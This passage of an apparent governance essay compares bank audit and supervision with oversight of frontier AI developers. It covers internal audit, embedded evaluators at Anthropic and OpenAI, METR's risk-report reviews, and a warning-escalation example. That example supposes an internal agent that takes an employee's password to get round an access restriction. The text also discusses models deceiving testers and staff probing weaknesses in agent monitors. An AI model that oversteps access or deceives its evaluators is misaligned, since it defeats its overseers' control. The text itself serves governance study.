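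The case differs from OpenAI's earlier caution over Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported in August that the company could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities. OpenAI expanded its testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, concluded that Astra was the first model to reach the critical threshold. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards while such a model is being developed, so a rule written in advance pushed the company toward caution.

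There is no comparable threshold for deception, but the framework lists five kinds of claim that could support a case that a model will not cause severe harm on its own. One is that the model shows very few signs of deception or similar behavior, and another is that it reliably follows instructions. If Jain's description is right, OpenAI would have struggled to make either claim about GPT-6.1 Astra. It could still have argued that monitoring or restricted permissions made the model safe enough, so someone had to judge that they did not.

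The public accounts do not identify that person. Under the framework, the decision belonged to the chief executive or a designee. Jain explained it to the press, but it is unclear whether she made it. It is also unclear whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended against release, whether anyone argued for going ahead, and whether the board's committee took part. The researchers who raised the concerns may have worked on the model themselves, in which case the first line corrected its own work.

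These details determine how much the case reveals about OpenAI's second line. If the chief executive agreed with the objection from the start, the episode shows that OpenAI's managers listened, which HBOS's managers often did not do. It does not show what would have happened if the chief executive had wanted to release the model anyway.

It is also unclear what OpenAI may still do with the model internally. According to Ray, Jain said OpenAI wanted its work on models to be safe inside the company as well as after release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day the company confirmed the decision, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Such a rule would let reviewers object months before launch, when fewer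 people have a stake in the outcome. OpenAI described its guidelines as early and was still working on a framework to put them into practice.

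## The third line: internal audit inside an AI developer

Outsiders cannot tell who stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, or whether OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group objected to it. An internal auditor could find out for the board by reading the group's recommendation, comparing its date with the date of the decision, and asking the people involved what they had seen. This work takes weeks and mostly happens after the decision, which is a problem at a company that releases models every month or two.

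### One audit from charter to follow-up

An audit department gets its powers from a charter, which sets out what the auditors may examine and whom they answer to. The board or its audit committee approves the charter and the yearly plan, evaluates the head of audit and oversees their pay. Most of the 373 heads of internal audit surveyed in late 2025, mainly in the United States, answer to their boards in this way (Morrison, 2026, *Internal Audit Function Comprehensive Benchmarking*). An AI company's charter should name model safety and internal deployment, because otherwise a research lead can refuse the auditors access by arguing that their job is to check the accounts.

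The auditors then decide what to audit. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick et al., 2025) describes the usual method. Auditors list the company's main risks and rate each one for likelihood and impact. They trace the steps by which a risk could lead to harm and note the controls along the way. Each control is a candidate for an audit. The head of audit chooses among them, and the board or one of its committees approves the plan, which typically covers 12 months.

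In Gomez and colleagues' illustrative list of risks, state theft of a model's weights scores 15, while staff misuse of an unreleased model scores 8 and has no date for its last assessment. The scores are only examples, but a real company could easily leave internal deployment off its audit plan for years, because a risk that nobody has examined gets a low score and so continues to go unexamined.

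Suppose the company in the earlier example does put internal deployment on its plan. Its safety framework requires testers to finish the hacking tests and the risk team to sign off before engineers may use a new model. The auditors pick a model that engineers started using in March.

Internal auditors ask whether the rules would control the risk if everyone followed them, and whether everyone did. Documents and interviews can answer much of the first question, but the second requires records that nobody prepared for the audit. For example, access logs might show that engineers first used the model on March 2, before the testers finished on March 9 and the risk team signed off on March 10.

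The auditors also compare digital fingerprints, short codes computed from a model's weights, to see whether the testers and the engineers had the same model. The codes differ because researchers kept training the model for three days after giving the testers a copy. In an interview, one engineer recalls asking in February whether the trial needed approval and getting no answer.

In the research lead's defense, the framework never defines internal deployment, and the lead regarded those first eight days as a trial. The auditors therefore fault both the rules and how people followed them.

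| Part of the finding | What the auditors write |
|---|---|
| Rating | High |
| What happened | Forty engineers used the model for eight days before sign-off, and the tests covered an earlier version |
| Why it matters | The model was running on company systems before anyone knew whether it could attack them |
| Recommendation | Count any use outside the training team as internal deployment, and block access until the risk team has approved that exact version |
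| Management's reply | Accepts the definition but wants an exemption for trials of up to a week |
| Owner and deadline | Head of research infrastructure, 60 days |

Management's reply matters as much as the finding, because the exemption would have excused seven of the eight days. The auditors cannot impose their recommendation, but they can tell the audit committee that they consider the reply inadequate.

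The auditors also state how much confidence the committee can have in their report. Auditors with enough evidence give "reasonable assurance". If the company withheld the access logs, they could offer only "limited assurance" and would have to explain why.

After 60 days, the auditors check the fix themselves. They try to open an unapproved model from an ordinary engineer's account, and they look at the next few internal deployments. Without this step, a manager can close a finding just by reporting that the work is done.

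### Schuett's case for an audit function

Schuett (2024), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, develops the part of his earlier proposal that concerned the third line. He is more specific here about what auditors might find. A developer's evaluations could mislead it for four reasons:

- The company may never test for a particular capability.
- Results from a laboratory may say little about how the model behaves in use.
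- The people who run the tests have often built the model and want to release it.
- Most tests look only at behavior, so a model capable of deceiving its testers might pass.

Auditors could examine how the company chooses its tests, and try to predict later results from earlier ones to see how well the tests generalize. If they have the skills, they could test for deception themselves. Schuett would also let them oversee discussions of test results and challenge biased interpretations. That last suggestion is risky because challenging a decision as it is being made is second-line work. An auditor who did so could not later assess independently for the board whether anyone had challenged the decision properly.

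His argument about safety frameworks is stronger. Several developers have promised to pause development or release if their safeguards are too weak for a model's abilities. A pause would be so expensive that everyone involved has a reason to conclude that the safeguards are good enough. An auditor whose pay and promotion do not depend on the release can more easily conclude that they are not.

Schuett's other two benefits are that internal auditors could give the board information and receive reports from whistleblowers. The OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 reportedly felt that he had withheld important information from them. Auditors might have supplied it, although Schuett admits that it is hard to know what they would have changed. Whistleblowers may trust auditors more than they trust managers, but Schuett notes that receiving their reports is not a typical job for internal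 audit. Auditors who run the reporting channel also cannot give independent assurance that it works.

Schuett concedes three limits. The first is that internal audit can slow a company down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work and risk assessment before releasing GPT-4, and he thinks it plausible that auditors would have found flaws in its methods, which might have delayed the release by more weeks or months. He replies that rushing is expensive too, since Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. But investors were reacting to a visible embarrassment. They may not react to a small chance of severe harm to other people, so a company's self-interest is a weaker argument for audit than the Bard case suggests.

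Another limit is capture by management, since senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are officially independent. The third is that internal audit depends on the auditors' ability and willingness to find faults, and few people know both auditing and frontier AI. Schuett's remedy, much as for the second line, is to train people from each field in the other.

He concludes that the benefits outweigh these limits. This seems right for friction and scarce skills, which make an audit department slower or less useful. Capture is worse, because a captured department can mislead the board into thinking it has an independent check. An AI company that sets up internal audit should therefore worry first about who appoints and pays the head of audit, and then about hiring enough machine learning experts.

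### Scope, staffing and access

Schuett left open how a developer would set up an internal audit function. Gomez and colleagues take up that question and divide what an audit could examine into three levels.

| Level | Example of a question | How fast the answer goes out of date | Cost and disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Do the tests find the model's real hacking ability? | Fast, as people discover new ways around safeguards | High |
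| System | Can the company detect misuse and protect the model's weights? | At a medium pace | Medium |
| Governance | Do the right people make release decisions with the right information? | Slowly | Low |

An audit at one level can miss a failure at another. A model audit does not test whether a thief could copy the weights. A system audit may show that the company would notice an attack on its filters, but not how often such attacks succeed. The paper illustrates the weakness of governance audits with Equifax, the credit agency that suffered a huge data breach in 2017. Equifax had a risk register and policies for handling incidents, but the attackers used a known vulnerability that it had not fixed.

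A company can staff internal audit in three ways. Its own employees know the systems and can examine secrets without taking them outside the company, but outsiders may not trust their findings. An outside firm looks more independent and can start quickly, but it knows less about the company, needs access to sensitive material and may hope to sell the company other services. In co-sourcing, which combines the two, an internal head of audit stays responsible for the charter, the audit plan and reporting to the board, and brings in outside specialists for particular audits. A company can also switch between these arrangements. The British bank Monzo began with fully outsourced internal audit in 2018, moved to co-sourcing and had a largely in-house team by 2024.

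Gomez and colleagues favor keeping an internal head of audit who can call on outside experts. This is probably the best choice for a frontier developer, mainly because it helps preserve secrecy. Internal auditors could inspect the most dangerous material themselves, while outside specialists relied on checklists and written answers.

That advantage is also the arrangement's main weakness, because if the outsiders see only what the insiders have selected, their opinion adds a respected name but little independent evidence. The outside experts would also inherit any error the internal auditors made, as in the common-cause failures described earlier. Letting the outsiders choose a few items to inspect directly, under supervision, would help.

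How much any of these auditors can conclude depends on the evidence they can access. Organization charts and board minutes show what the company intends, and procedures show how a control should work, but auditors need evidence such as interviews and incident records to see what people do in practice. Audits of a model or its security also need technical evidence such as logs and test results. The paper cites the Boeing 737 MAX, where audits of actual work found that people systematically failed to follow documented procedures.

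They suggest ways to give auditors sensitive evidence without creating a new risk of leaks. General auditors could read policies on ordinary company systems, while technical auditors could work in a "clean room", a sealed computing environment from which nobody can export data. The company could also limit how long auditors have access and how many queries they can make. OpenAI set such limits when it let the evaluator Apollo Research examine the hidden reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models.

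The proposal lets each company choose who decides what the auditors may see. If the head of research or security can refuse an auditor's request, management controls the evidence used to assess it. The head of audit should be able to appeal any refusal to the audit committee, and the audit report should list every refusal.

### What studies of internal audit have found

Internal audit is better supported by research than the three lines model as a whole, though much of the research measures something other than safety. Schuett cites a 2020 study in which Carcello and colleagues compared internally audited business units with unaudited ones. Audits were associated with a decline in the risk managers perceived.

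Comparing units is useful because differences between whole companies might only reflect how careful each company is. But the measure is what managers believed, so an audit may have led a unit to fix its problems or only reassured managers whose problems remained. False reassurance could be harmful at an AI company. A research lead who felt safer after an audit and therefore tested less would still count as a success in such a study.

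Schuett also lists three studies that link internal audit to better fraud prevention. Fraud is a real harm, so this is closer to what an AI company needs to know. But fraud is hard to measure, because good auditors find frauds that would otherwise stay hidden, and a company with more detected fraud may be the safer one. Fraud is also easier for auditors to recognize than a dangerous AI capability, because they have decades of experience with false invoices and nobody has a comparable catalog of the signs that a model is hiding an ability.

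Research on audits of computer systems is even more relevant. Steinbart and colleagues found in 2012 that such audits can improve information security. In the same year, Stoel and colleagues identified auditors' technical competence and good relations with the people they audit as factors in audit quality. Auditors at an AI developer depend on engineers to explain the systems, and engineers explain more to auditors they like. But auditors who value those relationships may hesitate to write a harsh report.

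Schuett cites several studies of how hard auditors find it to stay independent, including Roussy and Rodrigue's 2018 work on auditors who side with management. Such research can show how management captures auditors in organizations with proper charters and reporting lines, but not how often this happens or whether it would happen more or less often at an AI developer. The founders' prestige and the employees' shares suggest the risk there is considerable.

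This evidence supports using internal auditors at the system and governance levels, where their existing skills apply. There is no comparable evidence for audits of the models themselves. In 2024, Schuett hoped that researchers would study the first AI developer to set up an internal audit function.

### Annual audits and monthly releases

Companies typically audit high-risk areas once a year and lower-risk areas every two or three years. Gomez and colleagues report that major frontier models come out roughly every 110 days. The gap can be much shorter. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and had planned its successor for October. The table shows how many releases would fall within different audit periods if models came out every 110 days or every 30 days, which approximates the shorter gap.

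| Type of audit | Period | Releases in that period, one every 110 days | Releases in that period, one every 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual | 365 days between audits | 3.3 | 12.2 |
| Half-yearly | 183 days between audits | 1.7 | 6.1 |
| Quarterly | 91 days between audits | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| Rapid review after an event | 6–8 weeks to complete | 0.4–0.5 | 1.4–1.9 |

An annual audit that examined one release closely would miss about seven in ten releases at the slower pace and eleven in twelve at the faster. Quarterly audits would keep up with the slower pace, but their interviews and document requests would take time from the safety staff who have to test the next model. Gomez and colleagues call quarterly audits uncommon even in high-risk industries and would use them only for the most dangerous areas or after an incident.

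The audit plan can also go out of date. In August 2025 Anthropic described cyberattacks in which people used its model but still directed the operations themselves. By November it was reporting a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work. A company that set its audit plan that summer would have ranked its risks on the assumption that people direct such attacks, which no longer held. Revising the plan every quarter takes little more than the head of audit's time.

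One way to address the timing problem is continuous auditing, in which software checks controls all the time. In the worked example, a program could have compared the access logs with the risk team's approvals every hour. The auditors would then have learned about the unapproved model on March 2 instead of months later.

Automated auditing works well for facts that a computer can look up, but it does not help auditors judge whether the hacking tests were any good. It also requires engineers to build and maintain the software, collects sensitive data in one place, and creates another system that somebody has to audit. Once managers rely on an hourly alert from the auditors, the alert becomes one of the company's controls, and the auditors can no longer assess it independently. The first or second line should therefore run the alert, and internal audit should check that it works.

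Few audit departments seem ready to build such tools. In a webinar poll by the research firm Gartner (2026), 93% of audit leaders said their departments used AI to some extent, but 60% had no formal strategy for it. *Most chief audit executives can't tell you what AI is worth yet* (Markovic, 2026) reports that only 15% of the teams had structured uses for it. A frontier developer would have better engineers than most of these departments, but it would have to take them off building models.

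Another reply is to start an audit after a safety incident, an unexpected jump in a model's abilities, or a deployment without the required approval. The review takes six to eight weeks and gives only limited assurance. That is fast for an audit, but if the company releases models monthly, the next one would be out before the auditors finished. If auditors rely on the research lead to report these events, they will hear least about the deployments that most need an audit, so the company should notify them automatically whenever a new model gains users outside its training team.

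The most promising reply is to audit how the company makes decisions instead of auditing each model. The rules for approving a release change more slowly than the models do, so findings about those rules stay useful for longer. The danger, which Equifax illustrates, is that auditors approve a sensible procedure that people ignore. Auditors can guard against this by examining a sample of real decisions.

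Auditors can learn a lot from a modest sample. Suppose a company makes 40 internal deployment decisions in a year and skips a required step in four of them. If the auditors pick ten at random, they have a 70% chance of including at least one of the four. With 20, the chance is about 95%. This assumes that the auditors can recognize a skipped step and that the company has given them a complete list of its deployments, which they can check against the access logs.

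An AI company could therefore audit its decision process every year, sample individual decisions every quarter and leave the hourly checks to software. The board would then know whether it could trust the process behind each release, but it would not have an auditor's opinion on each model before launch, which no audit department could realistically provide.

### Who audits AI risk now

Outside the frontier companies, internal auditors have begun to include AI in their audit plans. Loupe (2026), in *AI Use Has Reached 90% in Internal Audit. Is Assurance Keeping Up?*, reports that 77% of internal audit functions have assessments of AI in their plans, though an assessment can mean anything from reading a policy to attacking a system. Klokner (2026), in *AI in the Audit Room*, writes that most organizations that use AI have a policy for it, but far fewer test whether the policy works. Auditors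 often find errors in AI output only after it has reached the board, a regulator or the public.

In a survey reported by CPA Practice Advisor, 28% of audit leaders were confident that their teams could audit AI risks effectively, and 63% of organizations had not formally defined how much AI risk they would accept or how they would govern it. Without such a definition, auditors have little to measure the company against. Frontier developers' safety frameworks do give auditors a standard to apply.

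Resources are also tight. According to the Internal Audit Foundation's *Internal Audit Is Being Asked to Do More with Less*, cybersecurity and information technology together take up about 20% of audit effort in most sectors and 16% at publicly traded companies. Audits of AI have to share that time with all other cybersecurity and IT work.

In 2024 Schuett thought that no frontier developer had an internal audit function. Anthropic now has one, with a head of internal audit, but its job advertisements describe work on the company's finances. The *Head of Business Controls*, a post in the internal audit team, would lead financial audits as the company prepares to go public. The *Head of IT SOX* would cover the computer systems behind this work. "SOX" is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law that requires listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting. Neither advertisement mentions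 checking model evaluations or compliance with the company's safety framework.

Job advertisements don't list everything a department does, and Anthropic could widen the team's duties. Some of the skills would transfer, since auditors who check access to an accounting system could also check who can alter a model. But the person in the IT role would design and implement controls as well as test them. If Anthropic extended that arrangement to AI safety, its auditors would be assessing their own work.

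The company has also advertised for a security controls assurance lead (2026), but the job is in its security governance, risk and compliance team, so it looks like a second-line role despite the word "assurance". The big technology companies already had audit departments, but Gomez and colleagues found little evidence at the end of 2025 that anyone was providing assurance on whether frontier developers followed their own safety frameworks.

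Reporting to the board would also give a new audit team at Anthropic less protection, because the managers have so much power over the company the board is supposed to oversee. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document it filed to sell shares, lists two of its founders as chief executive and president. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that a special class of share will let the founders largely run the company indefinitely. Together with the employees, they can also overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can choose some of the directors.

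## Outside auditors and regulators as a fourth line

Internal auditors depend on the board for protection, so they are vulnerable if managers control it. Banks also answer to outside auditors, whom the law requires, and to government supervisors, whom no bank can dismiss. Two researchers have proposed treating these outsiders as a fourth line. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies, but the evaluators are there by agreement with the companies, which can set many of the terms.

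### The proposal for banks

*The "four lines of defence model" for financial institutions* (Arndorfer and Minto, 2015), published by the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, traces the failures of the three lines model to four weaknesses. Three have come up already: first-line staff earn more by taking risks, second-line staff come to share the views of the people they monitor, and second-line staff often lack the skill to challenge those people. At the French bank Société Générale, the trader Jérôme Kerviel kept unauthorized positions for more than a year. Control staff repeatedly asked about irregularities but did not press him hard enough on his untruthful answers.

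The fourth weakness is in internal audit. Auditors decide what to examine by judging where the risks are, and if they judge badly, they audit the wrong things. Even when they choose well, they can be slow to report. Internal auditors at the Swiss bank UBS reviewed the desk that traded US mortgage derivatives before the financial crisis and found weak controls, but took months to finalize the report.

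Arndorfer and Minto propose that internal auditors, external auditors and supervisors work closely together. The three would agree on the scope of an audit and share their methods. Supervisors could demand any information the auditors held, and would warn the auditors about dangers they had noticed. Auditors who passed on confidential information in good faith would have legal protection. Contact between these groups had been poor. In one survey the paper cites, 70% of supervisors had access to audit information but only 50% reviewed it in their regular inspections.

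Arndorfer and Minto warn that a supervisor who helps to run a bank's controls may lose the independence needed to judge them, or start to interfere in the bank's strategy. They would therefore have one team of supervisors assess the internal auditors and another work with them. They also warn that several regulators may cover the same ground and that more information can make controls worse. They found no studies that directly addressed a model with a fourth line.

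The older complaint that sharing responsibility among three lines leaves nobody in charge applies even more to four. A research lead who knows that outsiders are checking a model may feel less need to check it. Silicon Valley Bank failed even though its supervisors had 31 open findings. Outside auditors also make mistakes. In a 2014 survey of audit inspections at the most important financial institutions, inspectors faulted the auditors' testing of internal controls in 27% of the audits they examined.

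Whether a fourth line is worth the complexity depends mainly on where it gets its evidence. In the earlier illustration, 63 faults in every 1,000 got past three lines that shared a blind spot. Adding a fourth line with the same blind spot would lower that number to about 60, while adding one without the blind spot would lower it to 13.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside evaluators used to test finished AI models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught this year's hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may also appear during internal deployment, or depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model.

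On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator of frontier models, now had access similar to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six staff have company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can't veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require some redactions.

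A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations.

| Evaluator | Access | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access | Its risk assessments, with any redactions Anthropic requires |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI may seek to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
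| METR at OpenAI | Saved versions of a model and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its findings, subject to redactions and requests for delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected alignment tests | A report on released models only; OpenAI may seek to redact non-public information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Researchers who analyze the inner workings of models | Lessons from the work, which is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

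OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that these terms fall short of that promise. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its own access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and OpenAI also had to approve the staff.

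Two of the limits on publication could hide serious problems. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This restriction would apply even if an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been switched off for a week.

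The evaluators did get the right to describe these limits. Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and Transluce will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, so readers will at least know where evidence is missing. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such rights an essential part of the agreement.

Outside evaluators are funded in different ways. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. METR raised about $71 million in funding commitments in roughly six months, according to its *Updates*. It acknowledges that AI companies have given it access to models and tokens, the units in which they meter use. Anthropic will pay Accenture for its evaluators. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that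 Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

The Apollo and Transluce pilots end on a fixed schedule. Transluce and OpenAI plan a deeper assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, which gives Transluce a reason to stay on good terms with the company it is assessing. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

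### Why they are not bank examiners

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the supervisors who work alongside employees in some banks as a precedent for embedded evaluators. The two are alike mainly in that both work on site. A resident bank examiner works for a government agency that has the legal right to see the bank's records and order it to fix problems. The bank can't choose its examiners or ask them to leave. An evaluator at an AI company can examine only what the company agrees to show, and can write about it but can't order changes.

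Unlike bank examiners, evaluators such as METR can warn the public while there is still time to act. Examiners' findings are normally confidential, and the letter that criticized all three lines at Silicon Valley Bank became public only after the bank had collapsed. But publicity is nearly all the power an evaluator has, while an examiner can issue orders without publishing anything, so redactions weaken an evaluator far more than secrecy weakens an examiner.

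### What METR added to Anthropic's risk report

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports give some idea of what outsiders contribute. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. It claims, among other things, that the models probably can't do much harm covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage in many cases.

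In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's opinion of this argument. METR's best guess was that the risk was low as of July, as Anthropic claimed, but it based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

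This is more useful than a simple pass or fail, which would tell a reader only that METR agreed with Anthropic. If the risk is low because a model isn't capable enough to do serious harm, the reassurance weakens with every more capable model. The reviewers had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public report, which led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

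The review took place before METR had employee-like access. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. A few people reading one confidential document found something the public could not have found, but they could report it only because Anthropic let them.

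METR had far more evidence for two assessments it published on November 5. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates research. Anthropic had changed this threshold since its previous risk report. The change may have been an improvement, but JPMorgan's new formula for value at risk shows why somebody outside the company should check such changes.

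The companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is reasonable to protect, and METR could list the important kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. But METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders can't judge whether it chose the right one.

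Deeper access therefore gave METR more information, but its readers had to trust it more. In October they could read its whole argument about a single document, while in November they had to accept its conclusions even though much of the support for them was missing.

Outsiders have also gathered their own evidence of faults by attacking companies' systems directly. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 probing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and discovered several new vulnerabilities. In October METR published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI, where one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, also found new weaknesses in three weeks. These findings are hard to dismiss as differences of opinion, and a few weeks of skilled work uncovered faults that the companies' own staff had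 apparently missed.

### Who counts as an independent auditor?

The White House Accord requires companies to use an independent outside auditor or evaluator. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who qualifies, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could comply through a thorough investigation, and another through a narrow review by a firm that helped design the controls. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their commercial relationships, published methods and independent checks on their work.

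Schellman, the firm Desai runs, sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from a rule that favored accredited firms. Such a rule could also shut out small nonprofits that know frontier models well but have never sought accreditation. Still, the gap Desai describes is real, and Desai concedes that neither assurance professionals nor technical evaluators are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the evaluators' methods as well as their independence.

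None of the evaluators working with Anthropic and OpenAI is free of ties. Gyges quotes METR as saying that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic will pay Accenture, which also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI. Goodfire reportedly turned down OpenAI's offer to buy it for more than $5 billion, which suggests it wants to stay separate, but Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work.

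Banking has rules for such conflicts. Arndorfer and Minto describe limits on how long an audit firm can serve a bank, restrictions on selling it other services, and bans on holding a stake in it. They also report criticism of Switzerland, where the regulator delegated much of its inspection work to licensed audit firms that the banks paid. The International Monetary Fund wanted the banks to pay into a fund that the regulator would run, so that no bank paid its own inspector. AI companies could adopt pooled funding without waiting for a law, and Anthropic has already said it prefers this approach.

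Insisting on perfect independence first would be a mistake. An evaluator with no ties to a company and no access to it could test only what any customer can test, and would have missed the weak monitoring that METR noticed. Perfect independence would also be hard to achieve, because the people who understand frontier models best will often know each other. But access creates a security risk, since every additional organization that holds a company's secrets is another target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in August, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

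It is better to accept some social ties and be strict about the terms a contract can set. The company may screen individual evaluators for security risks and conflicts of interest, but it shouldn't otherwise choose them, set their pay, or be able to end their work because of a bad report. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if the evaluators have too few resources or their findings carry little weight in decisions. Six evaluators at a company that trains several frontier models a year, for example, will have to leave most of its work unexamined.

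### What the law will require

Illinois has gone further than California or New York by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to do so, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, but the audits don't begin until 2028. Like internal audits, these yearly audits are better suited to checking a company's procedures than its individual releases.

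Congress is considering stronger measures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three proposals as they stood on December 4. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so the Illinois audits would continue.

| Proposal | Main difference |
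|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised by Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Places government evaluators inside AI companies |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to resident bank examination, because the evaluators would work for the government and the company couldn't dismiss them over an unwelcome finding. The bill has one Republican backer, and most of its measures wouldn't start for 18 months. The MONITOR Act would give the government more direct control over releases, but approval before release doesn't cover a model that a company keeps for its own use.

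Government evaluators would still have to decide how much to rely on the company's own staff. In March, Xiao (2026) reported in *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry* that risk managers feared the United States was substituting internal auditors for bank supervisors, which could compromise independence. Arndorfer and Minto wanted supervisors and internal auditors to work closely together, but they wanted supervisors to keep assessing the auditors. At Silicon Valley Bank, internal audit left the risk function out of its plans for two years, so supervisors who relied on those audits would have had no reason to examine that function.

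## How warnings reach the board, and what it can do with them

The board can overrule a company's managers or replace them, whereas an outside evaluator can publish a warning and a regulator can fine the company. To act in time, directors have to hear about a danger and understand it. Most warnings start with someone several levels below the board and pass through people who each shorten the message.

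### Seven steps from an engineer to a decision

Suppose the company in the earlier example is using its new agent internally. The agent cannot get into a server it needs, so it finds an employee's password and logs in with it. Seven things have to happen before the directors act.

| Step | What happens to the warning | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed | One engineer sees the login and finds it odd | Two others saw similar logins and took them for a bug |
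| Recorded | The engineer mentions it in a team chat, and someone logs it a week later | The agent's records from that day, which the system has deleted |
| Rated | The team rates it "medium" because nothing broke | How bad it could have been |
| Summarized | It becomes one of 40 medium incidents, down from 52 last quarter | What the agent did |
| Placed on an agenda | The 40 incidents go into an appendix | Any time to discuss them |
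| Understood | A director reads "credential reuse" and thinks of careless staff | That the agent got around a restriction |
| Acted on | The committee asks managers to keep an eye on it | A deadline and a responsible person |

In this example, small losses at each step stop many warnings from leading to action, even though nobody lies or hides anything. If each of the seven steps passes on 90% of serious warnings, and the losses are independent, only 48% of the warnings lead to action (0.9⁷). At 95% per step, 70% do. These rates are invented, but they show why a board can be badly informed even when people at every level of the company are conscientious.

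Part-time directors find it hard to notice what they haven't been told. Executives write the board's papers, propose its agenda and decide who presents, and they also know the vocabulary. A director who suspects that a summary is too optimistic usually has to ask the people who wrote it.

### Archegos: a warning that stopped below the board

Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion in March 2021 when a single client, Archegos Capital Management, could not pay what it owed. Archegos managed the fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager, and bet heavily on a few stocks through swaps. Under these contracts, the bank paid Archegos any gains on a stock, and Archegos paid the bank for any losses. To protect itself, the bank required Archegos to put up money in advance, called margin, against such losses. In 2019, the bank had agreed to cut Archegos's margin on new swaps from an average of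 20% to 7.5%.

Credit Suisse's staff noticed and recorded the danger from Archegos early. According to the bank's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), by August 2020 its estimate of what it could lose if Archegos defaulted was close to $530 million, against a limit of $20 million. The risk analyst who covered Archegos told his supervisor that the business's own risk team was understaffed and led by a salesperson who was still learning the job. The supervisor agreed. When they raised their concerns with that team, they were told it was making progress.

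The warning began to weaken when people assessed it. Many of them distrusted the loss estimate because the bank had changed the formula in January. A second measure, which simulated a severe market crash, also put Archegos far over its limit. The business asked to use a milder simulation called "Bad Week", and the risk staff gave in, but Archegos was still over the limit.

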